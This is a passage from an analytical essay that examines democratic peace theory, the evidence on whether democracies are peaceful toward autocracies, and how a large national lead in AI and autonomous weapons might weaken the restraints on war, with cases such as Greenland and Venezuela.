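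Greenland's parliament approved the security deal with the US in early November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Hindustan Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The deal would take effect once Denmark and Greenland had formally notified Washington, according to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*.

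There was no war, as the democratic peace predicts. But nearly every rival theory predicts the same thing, so the case doesn't help to choose between them. The United States and Denmark were allies with a common adversary in Russia. Both are rich and capitalist, and they have no disputed border. Denmark also depends on American protection and could not have won a war against the United States.

The course of the dispute is more informative. An American president threatened Denmark, which a norm of respect between democracies should have made unthinkable. Layne would recognise the pattern from 1895, when a stronger or less distracted democracy pressed its demands and the other made concessions. He would have more trouble explaining why the United States settled for less than it had demanded, despite its overwhelming power.

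Part of the answer may be that the United States had very little to gain from force. The 1951 pact, updated in 2004, already let it increase its troops in Greenland as long as it informed Denmark and Greenland first, according to ARY News' *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defence pact* (2026). In a takeover, it would have lost the alliance and gained legal ownership of an island where it could already station soldiers. Without records of the private discussions, it is hard to tell whether Trump was also worried about American voters or Congress. Congress never had to vote on the deal, which is an executive agreement and doesn't need the Senate's consent.

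The matter may not be over. On the day he signed, Trump didn't answer when reporters asked whether acquiring Greenland was off the table. He has since claimed that the United States "owns" it.

Researchers who code militarized disputes may eventually have to decide whether Trump's statements about Greenland count as a threat of force. If the statements count, the data will include a dispute between two democracies, the United States and Denmark, but a count of wars will still exclude it. The smaller members of a coalition led by the United States would be mistaken to take much comfort from the absence of war alone.

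### What would settle the question

The ideal experiment would choose countries at random, make them democracies and watch what happened. Researchers can get closer to this by comparing the same two states before and after both became democracies. This removes the influence of anything permanent, such as distance, but not of causes that changed at the same time as the governments. Gibler and McDonald both think that the important causes changed then.

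In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, because whether a bullet hits is close to random. They found that autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. In principle, researchers could check whether countries that became democratic in this way then had fewer disputes with other democracies.

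Assassinations provide far too few cases to show that democracy prevents war, even if it does. Jones and Olken's data include 59 successful assassinations. If about half the victims were autocrats, chance produced roughly four extra democracies. If each then faced 80 other democracies for 20 years, there would be 6,400 yearly observations of pairs. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dispute in each observation, researchers should expect about six disputes and, at one war for every thirty disputes, about a fifth of a war.

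Countries that stop being democratic could provide a better test of whether democracy causes peace. A country that slides into autocracy usually keeps its borders, its trading partners and, for a while, its allies. If it then has more disputes with its democratic neighbours, democracy was probably helping to keep the peace. If disputes don't increase for decades, the rival explanations look more plausible. The Democracy Action Lab asks whether the worldwide retreat of democracy will bring more war, and points out that the effect of that retreat will be hard to separate from the effects of simultaneous changes in trade and alliances.

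More evidence on pairs of democracies with no common enemy and no American protection would also help, because the theories disagree most about them. A weaker American commitment to Europe would create many such pairs, but it would also put those countries at some risk.

The most plausible view for now is that democracy causes some of the peace between democracies, and that common enemies, settled borders, trade and American power also cause some of it. How much each contributes is unknown. This matters for a growing coalition because a peace that depends partly on American protection or fear of China might not extend to every new member.

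Even a complete answer would concern only pairs of democracies, so it would not change the estimated risk of war between the United States and China. Imai and Lo compare pairs of democracies with all other pairs, including the United States and China, whose record of conflict is part of what makes democracies look peaceful by comparison. That pair ranks fourth among those that contribute most to the finding in *Triangulating War*.

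## Are democracies peaceful towards non-democracies?

Anyone who expects a far stronger United States to leave China alone because the United States is a democracy is relying on the monadic version of the democratic peace. Most of the research goes against that version.

### Who starts the disputes

Maoz and Abdolali (1989) used several measures of regime and conflict in *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976*, and found that on most of them individual democracies were no more peaceful than other states. According to the Democracy Action Lab, they also found that democracies do start conflicts with non-democracies.

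A country's overall conflict record can hide differences in how it treats democracies and autocracies. A democracy surrounded by other democracies might look peaceful even if it attacked every autocracy it could reach. Quackenbush and Rudy (2009), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, avoided this problem by studying pairs of states and recording which side started each dispute. Using four measures of democracy, they found "little, if any" support for the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful towards all states.

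Quackenbush and Rudy's 2006 draft gives detailed figures, though the published ones may differ slightly. It covers militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 between pairs of states that had a realistic opportunity to fight. Each pair appears twice per year, once with each state as the possible initiator. Quackenbush and Rudy count a state as a democracy if it scores at least +5 on the Polity scale, and cut-offs of 6 and 7 gave similar results. They control for distance, relative power, similarity of alliances and the number of years since the pair's last dispute.

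The table sets the yearly chance that one non-democracy starts a dispute with another at 100 and gives the other chances relative to that.

| Initiator | Target | Relative chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracy | Non-democracy | 100 |
| Democracy | Non-democracy | 132 |
| Non-democracy | Democracy | 180 |
| Democracy | Democracy | 84 |

Democracies start about 42 per cent of the disputes between democracies and non-democracies (132 out of 312). Non-democracies start the rest, so a supporter of the democracies can fairly call autocracies the bigger problem. But a democracy is also about a third more likely than a non-democracy to start a dispute with a non-democracy.

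The contrast is larger at the ends of the Polity scale. The chance of a dispute in a given year is 0.32 per cent for two complete autocracies, 0.35 per cent for two complete democracies and 1.08 per cent for one of each, about three times as high. When mixed pairs are the most prone to war, war rises before it falls as democracy spreads. However, these figures are for disputes, most of which never become wars.

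The political scientist Rudolph Rummel argued that democracies should be judged by how severe their wars are, not by how many they fight. He thought they might fight as many wars as other states, but less severe ones, because their citizens turn against the killing. Quackenbush and Rudy tested this in a draft paper using data on battle deaths up to 1997. On average, a democracy lost 5,985 soldiers in a war and a non-democracy lost 22,302, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But democracies killed 52,325 enemy soldiers on average, compared with 11,016 for non-democracies. These averages depend heavily on a few very large wars, and the model controls only for power, so the exact numbers don't mean much. They are still a problem for Rummel's argument, because he had looked only at democracies' own losses, and low losses on that side don't reassure a country worried about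 being attacked by a democracy.

### The best evidence for the monadic version

Boehmer (2008), in *A Reassessment of Democratic Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis*, studied individual states from 1884 to 1999 and found that democracies were less likely to start militarized conflicts. Political competition had a stronger effect than limits on the executive. Another version of the article, *A Re-assessment of Liberal Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis*, adds that when democracies do militarize a dispute, it is less likely to escalate.

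This seems to contradict Quackenbush and Rudy, but the table shows how both results could be true. If p is the share of democracies among the states that a country deals with, a democracy starts disputes at an average rate of 84p + 132(1 − p), and a non-democracy at an average rate of 180p + 100(1 − p). The rates are equal when p is 25 per cent. Above that, democracies start fewer disputes, because they start them less often with democracies than with non-democracies, while non-democracies do the reverse. A researcher who studied countries one at a time would then conclude that democracies were more peaceful, even though any given democracy would still be more likely than any given autocracy to start a dispute with an autocracy.

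Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88*, found that once a crisis had begun, whether a democracy used violence first depended mostly on whether its opponent was also a democracy. But they found evidence of a strong monadic effect on whether crises emerged at all, meaning an effect that holds whatever the opponent's regime. They controlled for whether a state was satisfied with the status quo, which matters because many democracies have been rich countries with little to gain from changing it. Quackenbush and Rudy read the same study less favourably, describing the peaceful effect of having one democracy in a pair as weak and saying it disappears with that control.

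Other support comes from studies that Quackenbush and Rudy review:

- Stuart Bremer found in 1992 that pairs with no democracy were more dangerous than pairs with at least one. Halvard Buhaug re-examined this in 2005. The effect vanished when he used statistical models that handled time better, and reversed when he used the Polity measure of democracy.
- Kenneth Benoit found stronger evidence than Bremer in 1996, but only for 1960 to 1980.
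- Paul Huth and Todd Allee found in 2002 that established democracies in territorial disputes were much more likely to negotiate than to threaten or use force.

Huth and Allee's finding is probably the most useful to supporters of a democratic coalition, since India, Japan and the Philippines all have territorial disputes with China. It is less relevant to the United States, which has no claim to Chinese territory and would most likely fight China over someone else's territory, such as Taiwan.

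The choice of years can also make democracies look peaceful. Doyle pointed out that an early study by Rummel, which found much less conflict among free states, covered only 1976 to 1980. Those years include the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and China's invasion of Vietnam, but narrowly exclude the American interventions in Angola and Nicaragua.

Democracies may well get into somewhat fewer crises than other states. But there isn't good evidence that they are more peaceful towards autocracies than autocracies are towards each other, and the best-known figures suggest the opposite.

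### Why trust stops at other democracies

Doyle's presumptions of amity and enmity both depend on whether a government has its people's consent. A government that rules by force lacks that consent, however it behaves abroad.

In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2*, Doyle (1983) shows how hard it is for a non-democratic government to win liberals' trust. He writes that during the Cold War, liberals saw a Soviet refusal to negotiate as a plot to take over the world and a Soviet offer to negotiate as a subtler plot, so neither response could ease their suspicion. Lobbies and election campaigns also reward politicians who exaggerate the threat.

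Doyle calls the result "imprudent vehemence", a phrase from the philosopher David Hume, who blamed the English for prolonging a war with France that they could have ended much earlier. His example from before the First World War is a 1907 memorandum in which Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, treated Germany's demands for colonies and influence as signs of a drive for world domination. Lord Sanderson, a retired colleague, replied that other rising powers had behaved in much the same way. Doyle admits that Crowe may have been right about Germany, but points out that he never asked whether Germany was pushier than France, or whether the United States was more capable of dominating the world.

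Doyle thinks this habit made liberal states miss chances for arms control agreements that would have benefited both sides. It also made them slow to exploit divisions among their enemies. The United States took ten years to take advantage of the split between China and the Soviet Union, which a government thinking only about the balance of power should have welcomed at once. With weak non-liberal states, the problem was that there was less to stop liberal governments from intervening. Doyle says their attempts to build liberal societies this way often failed.

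Doyle doesn't think liberal states are always too aggressive. Hume also accused the English of "careless and supine complaisance", and Doyle sees the same swings between war fever and appeasement in modern democracies. He accepts that some non-liberal states really were aggressive, and that the Americans and the Soviets would probably have been rivals whatever they believed. Speaking to the French online magazine La Vie des idées (2018), he again distinguished the defensive wars of liberal states from two kinds of war that Kant thought were wrong: ideological wars and commercial wars to protect property.

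Two parts of Doyle's account pose particular problems for supporters of AI dominance. First, he gives Soviet power and nuclear weapons much of the credit for keeping American policy prudent. Amodei thinks powerful AI might be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, which would remove a restraint that Doyle believes worked. Second, Doyle suggests that a steadier foreign policy might require a leader less constrained by the legislature and a public less concerned about the rights of foreigners. But he thinks those constraints and concerns keep liberal states at peace with each other, so weakening them to make policy more prudent might damage that peace.

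### Democracies tend to win

Voters may also hold a democracy back from war simply because they dislike losing. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies win about 80 per cent of their wars. They argue that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because voters may punish them for a defeat, and that soldiers from democratic societies fight better.

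Reiter and Stam tested these explanations in a 1998 article. If democracies fight better, they should win more often even when attacked. If they choose their wars better, their advantage should be greatest in the wars they start. Reiter later wrote that he and Stam had found strong support for the idea that democracies choose their wars carefully.

Several scholars disagree. Michael Desch argues that regime type hardly matters to who wins wars. Countries with wealth and powerful allies tend to win, and many democracies have both. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* argues that both the statistics and the historical cases count against the claim that democracies choose their wars carefully. Vietnam is an obvious problem for that claim. President Johnson escalated the war in 1965 partly because he feared the political cost of losing South Vietnam, even though some of his advisers doubted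 that he could win. Fear of voters may therefore lead leaders to start or escalate bad wars as well as avoid them.

*War Initiators and War Winners* suggests that democracies may win both because they choose their wars better and because they fight better. Using simulated data, it found that studying only one of these explanations can distort researchers' conclusions. The 80 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that democracies win than of why they win.

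Even if Reiter and Stam are right that democracies avoid wars they might lose, this restraint offers little protection to weaker states, because a democracy that fears defeat may have no objection to war itself.

### What an AI lead would do to that caution

Campbell and colleagues use a simple model in which a state starts a fight if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of winning, is greater than the losses from fighting. A large lead in AI would raise the chance of winning and might reduce the losses, so some wars would become worth starting.

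For example, suppose a democracy could start any of ten wars, with chances of winning of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. If it insists on at least an 80 per cent chance, it would start two. If AI halves its chance of losing each war, it would start four. An autocracy that accepted a 50 per cent chance would go from five wars to ten with the same lead. On these invented numbers, a democratic lead is safer than an autocratic lead but more dangerous than the previous balance.

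An important objection is that a government sure to lose a war may give way before the fighting starts, as France did at Fashoda. A lopsided balance of power could therefore produce fewer wars and more submission.

Quackenbush and Rudy's draft allows a rough check on this because it estimates how relative power, measured by an index of population, industry and military strength, affects who starts disputes. When a state's share of the pair's combined power rises from half to nine-tenths, it becomes about 35 per cent more likely to start a dispute and its rival becomes about 26 per cent less likely. Applying this shift to the democracy in the table's mixed pair raises its figure from 132 to 178 and lowers the non-democracy's from 180 to 134. The total stays at 312, but the share of disputes started by the democracy rises from 42 to 57 per cent.

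If that pattern held for AI, a democracy's lead would deter the autocracy, but the democracy would start more disputes itself, roughly cancelling the gain. The estimate is limited because it averages over every kind of state, it covers threats as well as wars, and an index based on measures like steel production and troop numbers can't show how much a lead in AI would matter. Still, supporters of the argument often count the attacks that a lead would deter and leave out the ones it would tempt the leading state to make.

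### Venezuela and other recent cases

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed sites in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Venezuela was not a democracy by most definitions. In 2024 its electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results, and the opposition released tally sheets showing that its candidate had won easily.

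The US government described the raid as a law-enforcement operation, with military support, against Maduro, an indicted man it did not recognise as president. Trump also said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time and that American oil companies would enter the country. Venezuela's government called the raid an act of military aggression and a kidnapping, and said the Americans wanted the country's oil and minerals. Maduro pleaded not guilty.

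The case fits Reiter and Stam's account fairly well, since the United States attacked a much weaker country and achieved its immediate aim within hours. It also fits Doyle's commercial and ideological motives, because the United States cited both Maduro's illegitimacy and Venezuela's alleged taking of American oil assets. Congress had not authorised the attack. Anyone who expects legislatures to restrain a democracy with a lead in AI has to explain why Congress didn't restrain the United States here, although a quick raid is easier to launch without Congress than a long war.

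Later that month Trump turned to negotiation over Greenland. He had used force against an autocracy but negotiated with a democracy, which may support the dyadic version. But Denmark was also an ally, and attacking it would have done the United States far more harm than attacking the autocracy.

Other recent cases have different justifications. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 after al-Qaeda, which the Taliban was sheltering, killed nearly 3,000 people in America. It invaded Iraq in 2003 on much weaker grounds. In 2011 a NATO-led coalition bombed Libya under a UN Security Council resolution authorising force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government. Gaddafi called the bombing colonial aggression. Russia and China, which had abstained on the resolution, later complained that the coalition had used it to overthrow him. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian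 nuclear sites to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran said its programme was peaceful.

### Provocation and just cause

Defenders of democracies can reasonably reply that the side that makes the first military move may not be the side that caused the conflict. Britain declared war on Germany in 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland. An autocracy can also provoke a democracy without using force against it, by sheltering terrorists or massacring its own citizens. If autocracies do such things more often than democracies do, democracies will start more disputes with them than with each other, even if they aren't prejudiced against autocracies.

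The reply is less helpful in the case of China. China struck first in October 1950, when its troops attacked American and allied forces in Korea. But the Americans were advancing towards the Chinese border, and Beijing had warned them not to. Each government believed the other had provoked it. If democracies presume that autocracies are aggressive, as Doyle argues, they will see provocation where another government might see self-defence.

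Even if it was right to bomb Libya to protect civilians, the bombing was still an act of war. Supporters who defend such wars as just have changed their conclusion from "a democratic lead would make war less likely" to "a democratic lead would make any wars more justified". That may be worth having, but it would not reassure the Chinese government, which can't be sure what Washington will consider a just cause.

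Better data could separate provocation from prejudice:

- **What the initiator wanted.** The Correlates of War project records which states in a dispute wanted to change the status quo, and whether they wanted territory, a new policy or a new government. If democracies mostly start disputes to defend existing arrangements, provocation becomes more plausible. If they mostly seek to change the other side's government, Doyle's explanation does.
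- **What happened beforehand.** Records of arrests, seized ships, sanctions and support for armed groups would show which side first raised the tension, before either used its military.
- **How others responded to the same act.** Researchers could compare how democracies and autocracies react when an autocracy seizes a ship or tests a missile. If democracies respond with force more often to similar acts, provocation can't be the whole explanation.
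- **What happens when a democracy's power jumps.** The United States became much stronger relative to its rivals after 1991, while its political system stayed much the same. If it then started more disputes with autocracies that were behaving no worse than before, its earlier restraint probably owed more to Soviet power than to democracy.

The last comparison is the closest available analogy to a lead in AI, but it involves only one country, and the Soviet collapse also set off new conflicts that drew in the United States, such as those in Yugoslavia.

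## Why democracies might not fight each other, and whether AI changes that

Researchers have several explanations for the peace between democracies, and AI would not affect them all in the same way. If democracies avoid wars because voters don't want to die in them, machines that fight in place of soldiers could remove that reason. The machines might make little difference if democracies keep the peace because they trust each other.

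### Trust between democracies

Russett's explanation from norms is that democratic politicians are used to settling conflicts through elections, courts and compromise, and losing a vote doesn't normally put them in prison. When two democracies quarrel, each expects the other to seek a peaceful settlement too, so neither has to strike first out of fear. They can't expect this of an autocrat who keeps power by force. Holding back might only make his attack easier, so a democracy facing him also prepares for violence.

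Owen, in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994), puts more weight on perception. Like Doyle, he thinks liberal citizens trust countries they regard as liberal and suspect the rest. These citizens use elections, newspapers and legislatures to make their leaders act accordingly. On this view, a country's free elections don't protect it from a rival that doesn't recognise them as free.

However, national interests can shape which countries people see as democratic. The political scientist Ido Oren pointed out in 1995 that Woodrow Wilson, as a young scholar, considered Germany one of the most advanced constitutional states. As president, Wilson took the United States to war against Germany, which he then described as an autocracy. Germany's constitution had hardly changed in between, so the rivalry probably changed how Americans saw the country. If good relations make a country look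 democratic, its democratic image can't fully explain the good relations.

Mutual trust doesn't depend on wars being expensive, so it should survive autonomous weapons better than most of the other causes of democratic peace. But a democracy that used AI to monitor its own citizens might stop looking liberal to its allies and lose their trust. Ministers also need time to act on their trust in each other. If two navies' automated defences fire on each other before either minister hears of the incident, the ministers have to resolve a crisis they might otherwise have prevented.

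### Leaders who need many supporters

In 1999, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith offered an explanation that doesn't require democracies to like each other. In their account, every leader relies on a group of supporters called the winning coalition, which may be a few generals and officials in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy. A leader can reward supporters privately, with money and jobs, or through policies that benefit everyone, such as winning a war. Private rewards work best when few people have to share them.

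Suppose an autocrat with 10 supporters and a democrat with 1,000 each have 100 units to spend. In a war, an extra 30 units of effort would raise the chance of victory from 50 to 80 per cent. Victory is worth 5 units to each supporter, so the extra effort is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units to each. It would cut the private reward of each of the autocrat's supporters from 10 units to 7, so they would rather he spent the money on them. The democrat's supporters would each go from 0.1 units to 0.07, so they want the leader to try harder.

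Private rewards also protect an autocrat who loses a war. His supporters would risk 10 units by deserting him, whereas a democrat's supporters risk almost nothing by voting for someone else. Suppose that holding office is worth 100 to either leader and winning a war adds 25. A democrat who loses the war also loses office, while an autocrat who loses stays in power but is 25 worse off. If p is the chance of victory, the democrat prefers war to a settlement that changes nothing only when 125p > 100, which means p must be above 80 per cent. The autocrat prefers war when 125p + 75(1 − p) > 100, which means p only has to be above 50 per cent.

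If either side can avoid a war by settling, war happens only when both prefer to fight. The two sides' true chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, but two democracies would fight only if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 160 per cent. One or both would have to be wildly overconfident. The threshold is 130 per cent for a democracy and an autocracy, and just over 100 per cent for two autocracies.

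These invented numbers make mixed pairs less prone to conflict than pairs of autocracies, but Quackenbush and Rudy found the opposite. The original model comes closer to the data because its democracies try harder in wars, which makes autocracies tempting targets for them. The model also gives a strong democracy little reason to spare a weak country, so colonial wars don't contradict it.

The number of supporters may matter less than who they are. *The Suffragist Peace* (2024) concludes that the evidence is consistent with women's suffrage, and not only democracy itself, causing the democratic peace. The effect of suffrage is hard to separate from other explanations because many countries gave women the vote within a few decades of each other, around the two world wars.

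AI could make extra effort worthwhile for autocrats too. If automated factories and drones cut the resources it requires from 30 units to 3, each of the autocrat's supporters would give up only 0.3 units for a gain of 1.5. They would then want him to try harder, and democracies would lose their advantage in effort. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He expects automated weapons to make loyal soldiers less important and automated research to reduce democracies' lead in military technology.

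AI might also help leaders estimate their chances of winning a war more accurately. The Decoder lists a strategic AI adviser, or "virtual Bismarck", among the tools Amodei fears in the hands of autocrats. If both sides had accurate advisers, their leaders would be overconfident less often and some wars would be avoided, whatever the type of regime. But such an adviser would also tell a democracy with a large lead in AI that its chance of winning was well above 80 per cent.

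### Threats that other states believe

In James Fearon's 1994 theory, governments in a crisis don't know whether their rivals are bluffing, and leaders risk little by bluffing if nobody punishes them for backing down. Leaders who back down from a public threat may be punished at home, which Fearon called audience costs. If voters make this punishment harsher in democracies, democratic leaders will bluff less and other governments will have more reason to believe their threats.

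For example, suppose that 40 out of 100 leaders in a crisis are willing to fight. If leaders can bluff without consequence, all 100 make threats, and the other side can infer only that there is a 40 per cent chance of war. If audience costs deter all but 10 of the 60 bluffers, then 40 of the 50 leaders who make threats mean them. The other side now faces an 80 per cent chance of war and has a much better reason to compromise. When both countries are democracies, each can better judge whether the other's threats are real.

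Kenneth Schultz argues that open political opposition also gives foreign governments information. Opposition parties want to win elections, so they tend to support threats that look likely to succeed and attack ones that look reckless. Their support therefore signals to the foreign government that a threat is serious. At Fashoda, Britain's Liberal opposition backed the government while French politics was in turmoil over the Dreyfus affair, and France gave way. Schultz also found that countries were less likely to respond with force to threats from democracies.

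Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that few cases in the usual data sets contained a real threat, meaning a demand backed by a warning. Many militarized disputes are border clashes or seizures of fishing boats. The lack of a military response also doesn't show that a threat worked, because the target may have ignored it. In a set of about 200 real threats made between 1918 and 2001, they found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

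Autocrats can also answer to a domestic audience. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that leaders of one-party states often face colleagues who can remove them, so their threats can be credible. Whether this applies to China depends on how much power the rest of the Communist Party leadership still has over Xi Jinping.

Signalling is probably the weakest of the explanations on current evidence, but AI could strengthen or weaken it. Software that analyses satellite images and shipping data could show whether a government is preparing for the war it threatens. It would work on autocracies too, since it doesn't rely on a free press. But it would be less useful for judging a rival's AI, because a data centre's appearance reveals little about what its models can do.

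Forgeries could make signals less reliable. In March 2022 hackers circulated a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and he denied it quickly. A better forgery could show a leader making a threat, and a leader who had really made one could escape the audience costs by calling the recording fake. If being able to deny threats encouraged 40 of the 60 bluffers in the example to make them, there would be only a 50 per cent chance that a leader who made a threat meant it. Democracies might suffer more from this than autocracies, because Schultz's signal depends on foreigners being able to tell what the opposition really thinks.

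### What voters say about attacking democracies

Experiments on voters avoid many of the problems with historical data. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, gave people in the United States and Britain a story about a country close to building nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear sites. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that the country was or was not a democracy. The story also varied other facts, such as whether the country was an ally.

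Calling the country a democracy reduced support for a strike by about 11 percentage points in the United States and 13 in Britain, where support fell from roughly a third to a fifth. Participants thought that a democracy was less of a threat and that attacking it was less moral. They didn't expect a strike on a democracy to be much costlier or more likely to fail, so expectations about cost and failure explain little of the difference in support.

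Fear of casualties, the factor AI is most likely to reduce, therefore seems to explain little of voters' special reluctance to attack democracies. If voters in real crises think the same way, autonomous weapons would not necessarily end the peace between democracies.

In the experiment, voters were readier to bomb the autocratic version of the country than the democratic one, even though both behaved identically. Doyle's presumption of enmity would predict this difference. One could defend the voters by arguing that an autocracy with nuclear weapons really is more dangerous.

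Researchers repeated the experiment in seven countries in early 2023, with about 3,000 attentive participants in each. The average effect was about half the original size. The effect was clear in Brazil, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United States, weaker in Nigeria, and almost exactly zero in India. Indians in the sample showed the least support for democratic norms, and India has also fought Pakistan when Pakistan had an elected government. The missing effect in India is a problem for the argument because the country would be one of the most important members of any democratic coalition.

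Race could also distort the result if people hear "democracy" and imagine a white country. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that this explains most of the result. For this to be true, the word must make people more likely to assume the country is white, and that assumption must make them less willing to attack. If, hypothetically, the word raised the share of people who imagine a white country by 20 percentage points, and imagining one lowered support for an attack by 10 points, race would account for 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of an 11-point effect.

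In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the data and found neither link. In an earlier survey, people who had to guess a country's race were more likely to say "white" if it was a democracy. But when participants described the country in their own words, none of the hundreds of answers mentioned skin colour. In the critics' own experiments, people were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country, and they were still reluctant to attack democracies when they knew the population's race. Tomz and Weeks are defending their own work, but the evidence seems to support them.

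A larger doubt is whether voters' answers matter in a crisis. Participants decided alone, in a few minutes, without a president telling them that the other country was not a true democracy. An 11-point gap could stop a war that voters were divided over, but it would do less to stop one that a popular leader had already begun.

### Rosato's objections

In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), Sebastian Rosato doesn't dispute that democracies rarely fight each other, but he argues that none of the usual explanations for this works as its supporters claim.

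- **Norms.** Democracies fought colonial wars against people who posed no threat to them, and during the Cold War the United States helped to undermine several elected governments. Rosato concludes that they don't reliably apply their domestic norms abroad or trust each other when their interests clash.
- **Accountability.** Voters may remove a democratic leader who loses a war, but a defeated autocrat may face exile, prison or death. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of defeat in the Falklands in 1982 and later went to prison. If all autocrats expected this, the threshold in the example above would be at least as high for them as for democrats.
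- **Public opinion.** Most wars cost most voters little, patriotism often outweighs the cost, and leaders shape opinion as well as follow it.
- **Slow decisions.** Democracies can act quickly and secretly. In 1956 Britain and France planned an attack on Egypt with Israel and hid the arrangement from their own legislatures.
- **Information.** Open debate can confuse foreigners. In July 1914 the British cabinet was so divided over whether to fight that Germany could reasonably hope it would stay out.

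Critics replied in the same journal in 2005. David Kinsella argued that Rosato had often tested the wrong version of the theory, because colonial wars are not evidence of how democracies treat each other. Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke argued that the mechanisms only make war less likely, so individual failures can't refute them. They also raised the problem of selection bias. Suppose that signalling settles 90 out of 100 quarrels before they become crises. A historian who studies the other ten will find that signalling failed in all of them.

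Doyle replied that representative government, respect for rights and trade work together, so no one of them should be expected to produce peace alone. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure on whichever part was missing. Rosato's criticism of accountability seems the strongest, because he disputes a claimed difference between democracies and autocracies, not just the size of an effect. His argument against norms is weaker for wars than for covert action.

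### Wars without casualties

AI seems most likely to weaken voters' fear of the deaths and taxes that war brings. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley argues that this fear has already weakened in rich democracies, because they fight with expensive equipment instead of large numbers of soldiers. Wealthier taxpayers pay for most of the equipment, so the typical voter gets the benefits of a war while paying less than an equal share of its cost.

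Suppose a country has five voters with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 250. A war would cost 100 and be worth 15 to each of them, or 75 in total, so it isn't worth fighting. If all five had to serve in the army and each bore a fifth of the cost, they would all lose 5 and oppose it. But if a flat income tax paid for machines to fight instead, the three poorest voters would pay 5, 7.5 and 10. Each would gain from the war, and they would outvote the others.

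More inequality makes this worse. If the richest voter's income rose to 650, the middle voter's share of the tax would halve, and a majority would support a war worth only 6 to each voter. In *AI and Democracy*, Boix expects AI to increase income inequality by changing the kinds of jobs available, and thinks it could concentrate capital ownership. But Caverley's argument depends on governments being able to tax the rich, and owners of AI companies might be able to move their wealth abroad.

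Some experimental evidence suggests that personal risk affects support for war. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less supportive of a war if it would involve conscription. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that drones affected Americans' support for military action, but that the effects varied with the kind of mission. Autonomous weapons are therefore unlikely to make voters favour every war, but they might make voters less likely to object to small ones.

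Machines can also make a crisis less dangerous once it has started. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games, military officers were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft but escalated less when they lost a drone. AI may lead to more small uses of force without leading to as many large wars.

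### Decisions that legislatures don't see

Legislatures restrain a leader only if they know about a war in time and have the right to vote on it. Remote weapons have already weakened this restraint. Under the War Powers Resolution, an American president must stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress approves. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration said the operation didn't count as "hostilities" under the resolution, partly because American forces faced so little danger. A government with autonomous weapons could make the same argument about much larger operations.

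AI could also shorten the time leaders have to make a decision. If each side's systems can detect and answer an attack within seconds, leaders will want to authorise responses in advance, and a legislature would be voting on a general rule long before it knew the circumstances. A government may also be able to wage a cyber campaign for months without voters or the opposition learning of it. This secrecy would weaken signalling too, because an opposition party can't reveal anything about a threat it hasn't heard of.

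Amodei suggests that fully autonomous weapons should be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority. These safeguards might prevent a coup but would do less to prevent an unwise war, because a president who orders an attack on a foreign country usually has lawyers who say it is legal.

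### Which causes would protect an autocracy

Only some of the proposed causes would restrain a democracy that faced China.

| Proposed cause | Does it restrain a democracy facing an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| Norms of compromise | Hardly, because the democracy doesn't expect the autocracy to share them |
| Recognition as a fellow liberal state | No, and suspicion of illiberal states may make war more likely |
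| Fear of casualties and taxes | Yes, as long as voters bear enough of the cost |
| Fear of losing the war | Yes, if the autocracy is strong enough to win |
| Votes and debate in the legislature | Yes, if they happen before the war |
| Credible threats | Partly, since the autocracy can read the democracy better than the reverse |

Political competition may belong in both groups. According to the Democracy Action Lab, Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues found in 2017 that competition makes leaders think harder before starting a conflict with another democracy. A war against a democracy is harder to justify than one against an autocracy, so the opposition can more easily criticize the government for it.

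A large lead in AI would most weaken the restraints that keep a democracy from attacking an autocracy, which are fear of casualties, fear of defeat and legislative delay. Trust and moral reluctance are most likely to survive, but they mainly restrain democracies from fighting each other. AI could therefore leave the peace between democracies largely intact while making a democracy more dangerous to an autocracy. This also gives autocracies a reason to worry about falling behind in AI.

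### Whether the leading states will stay democratic

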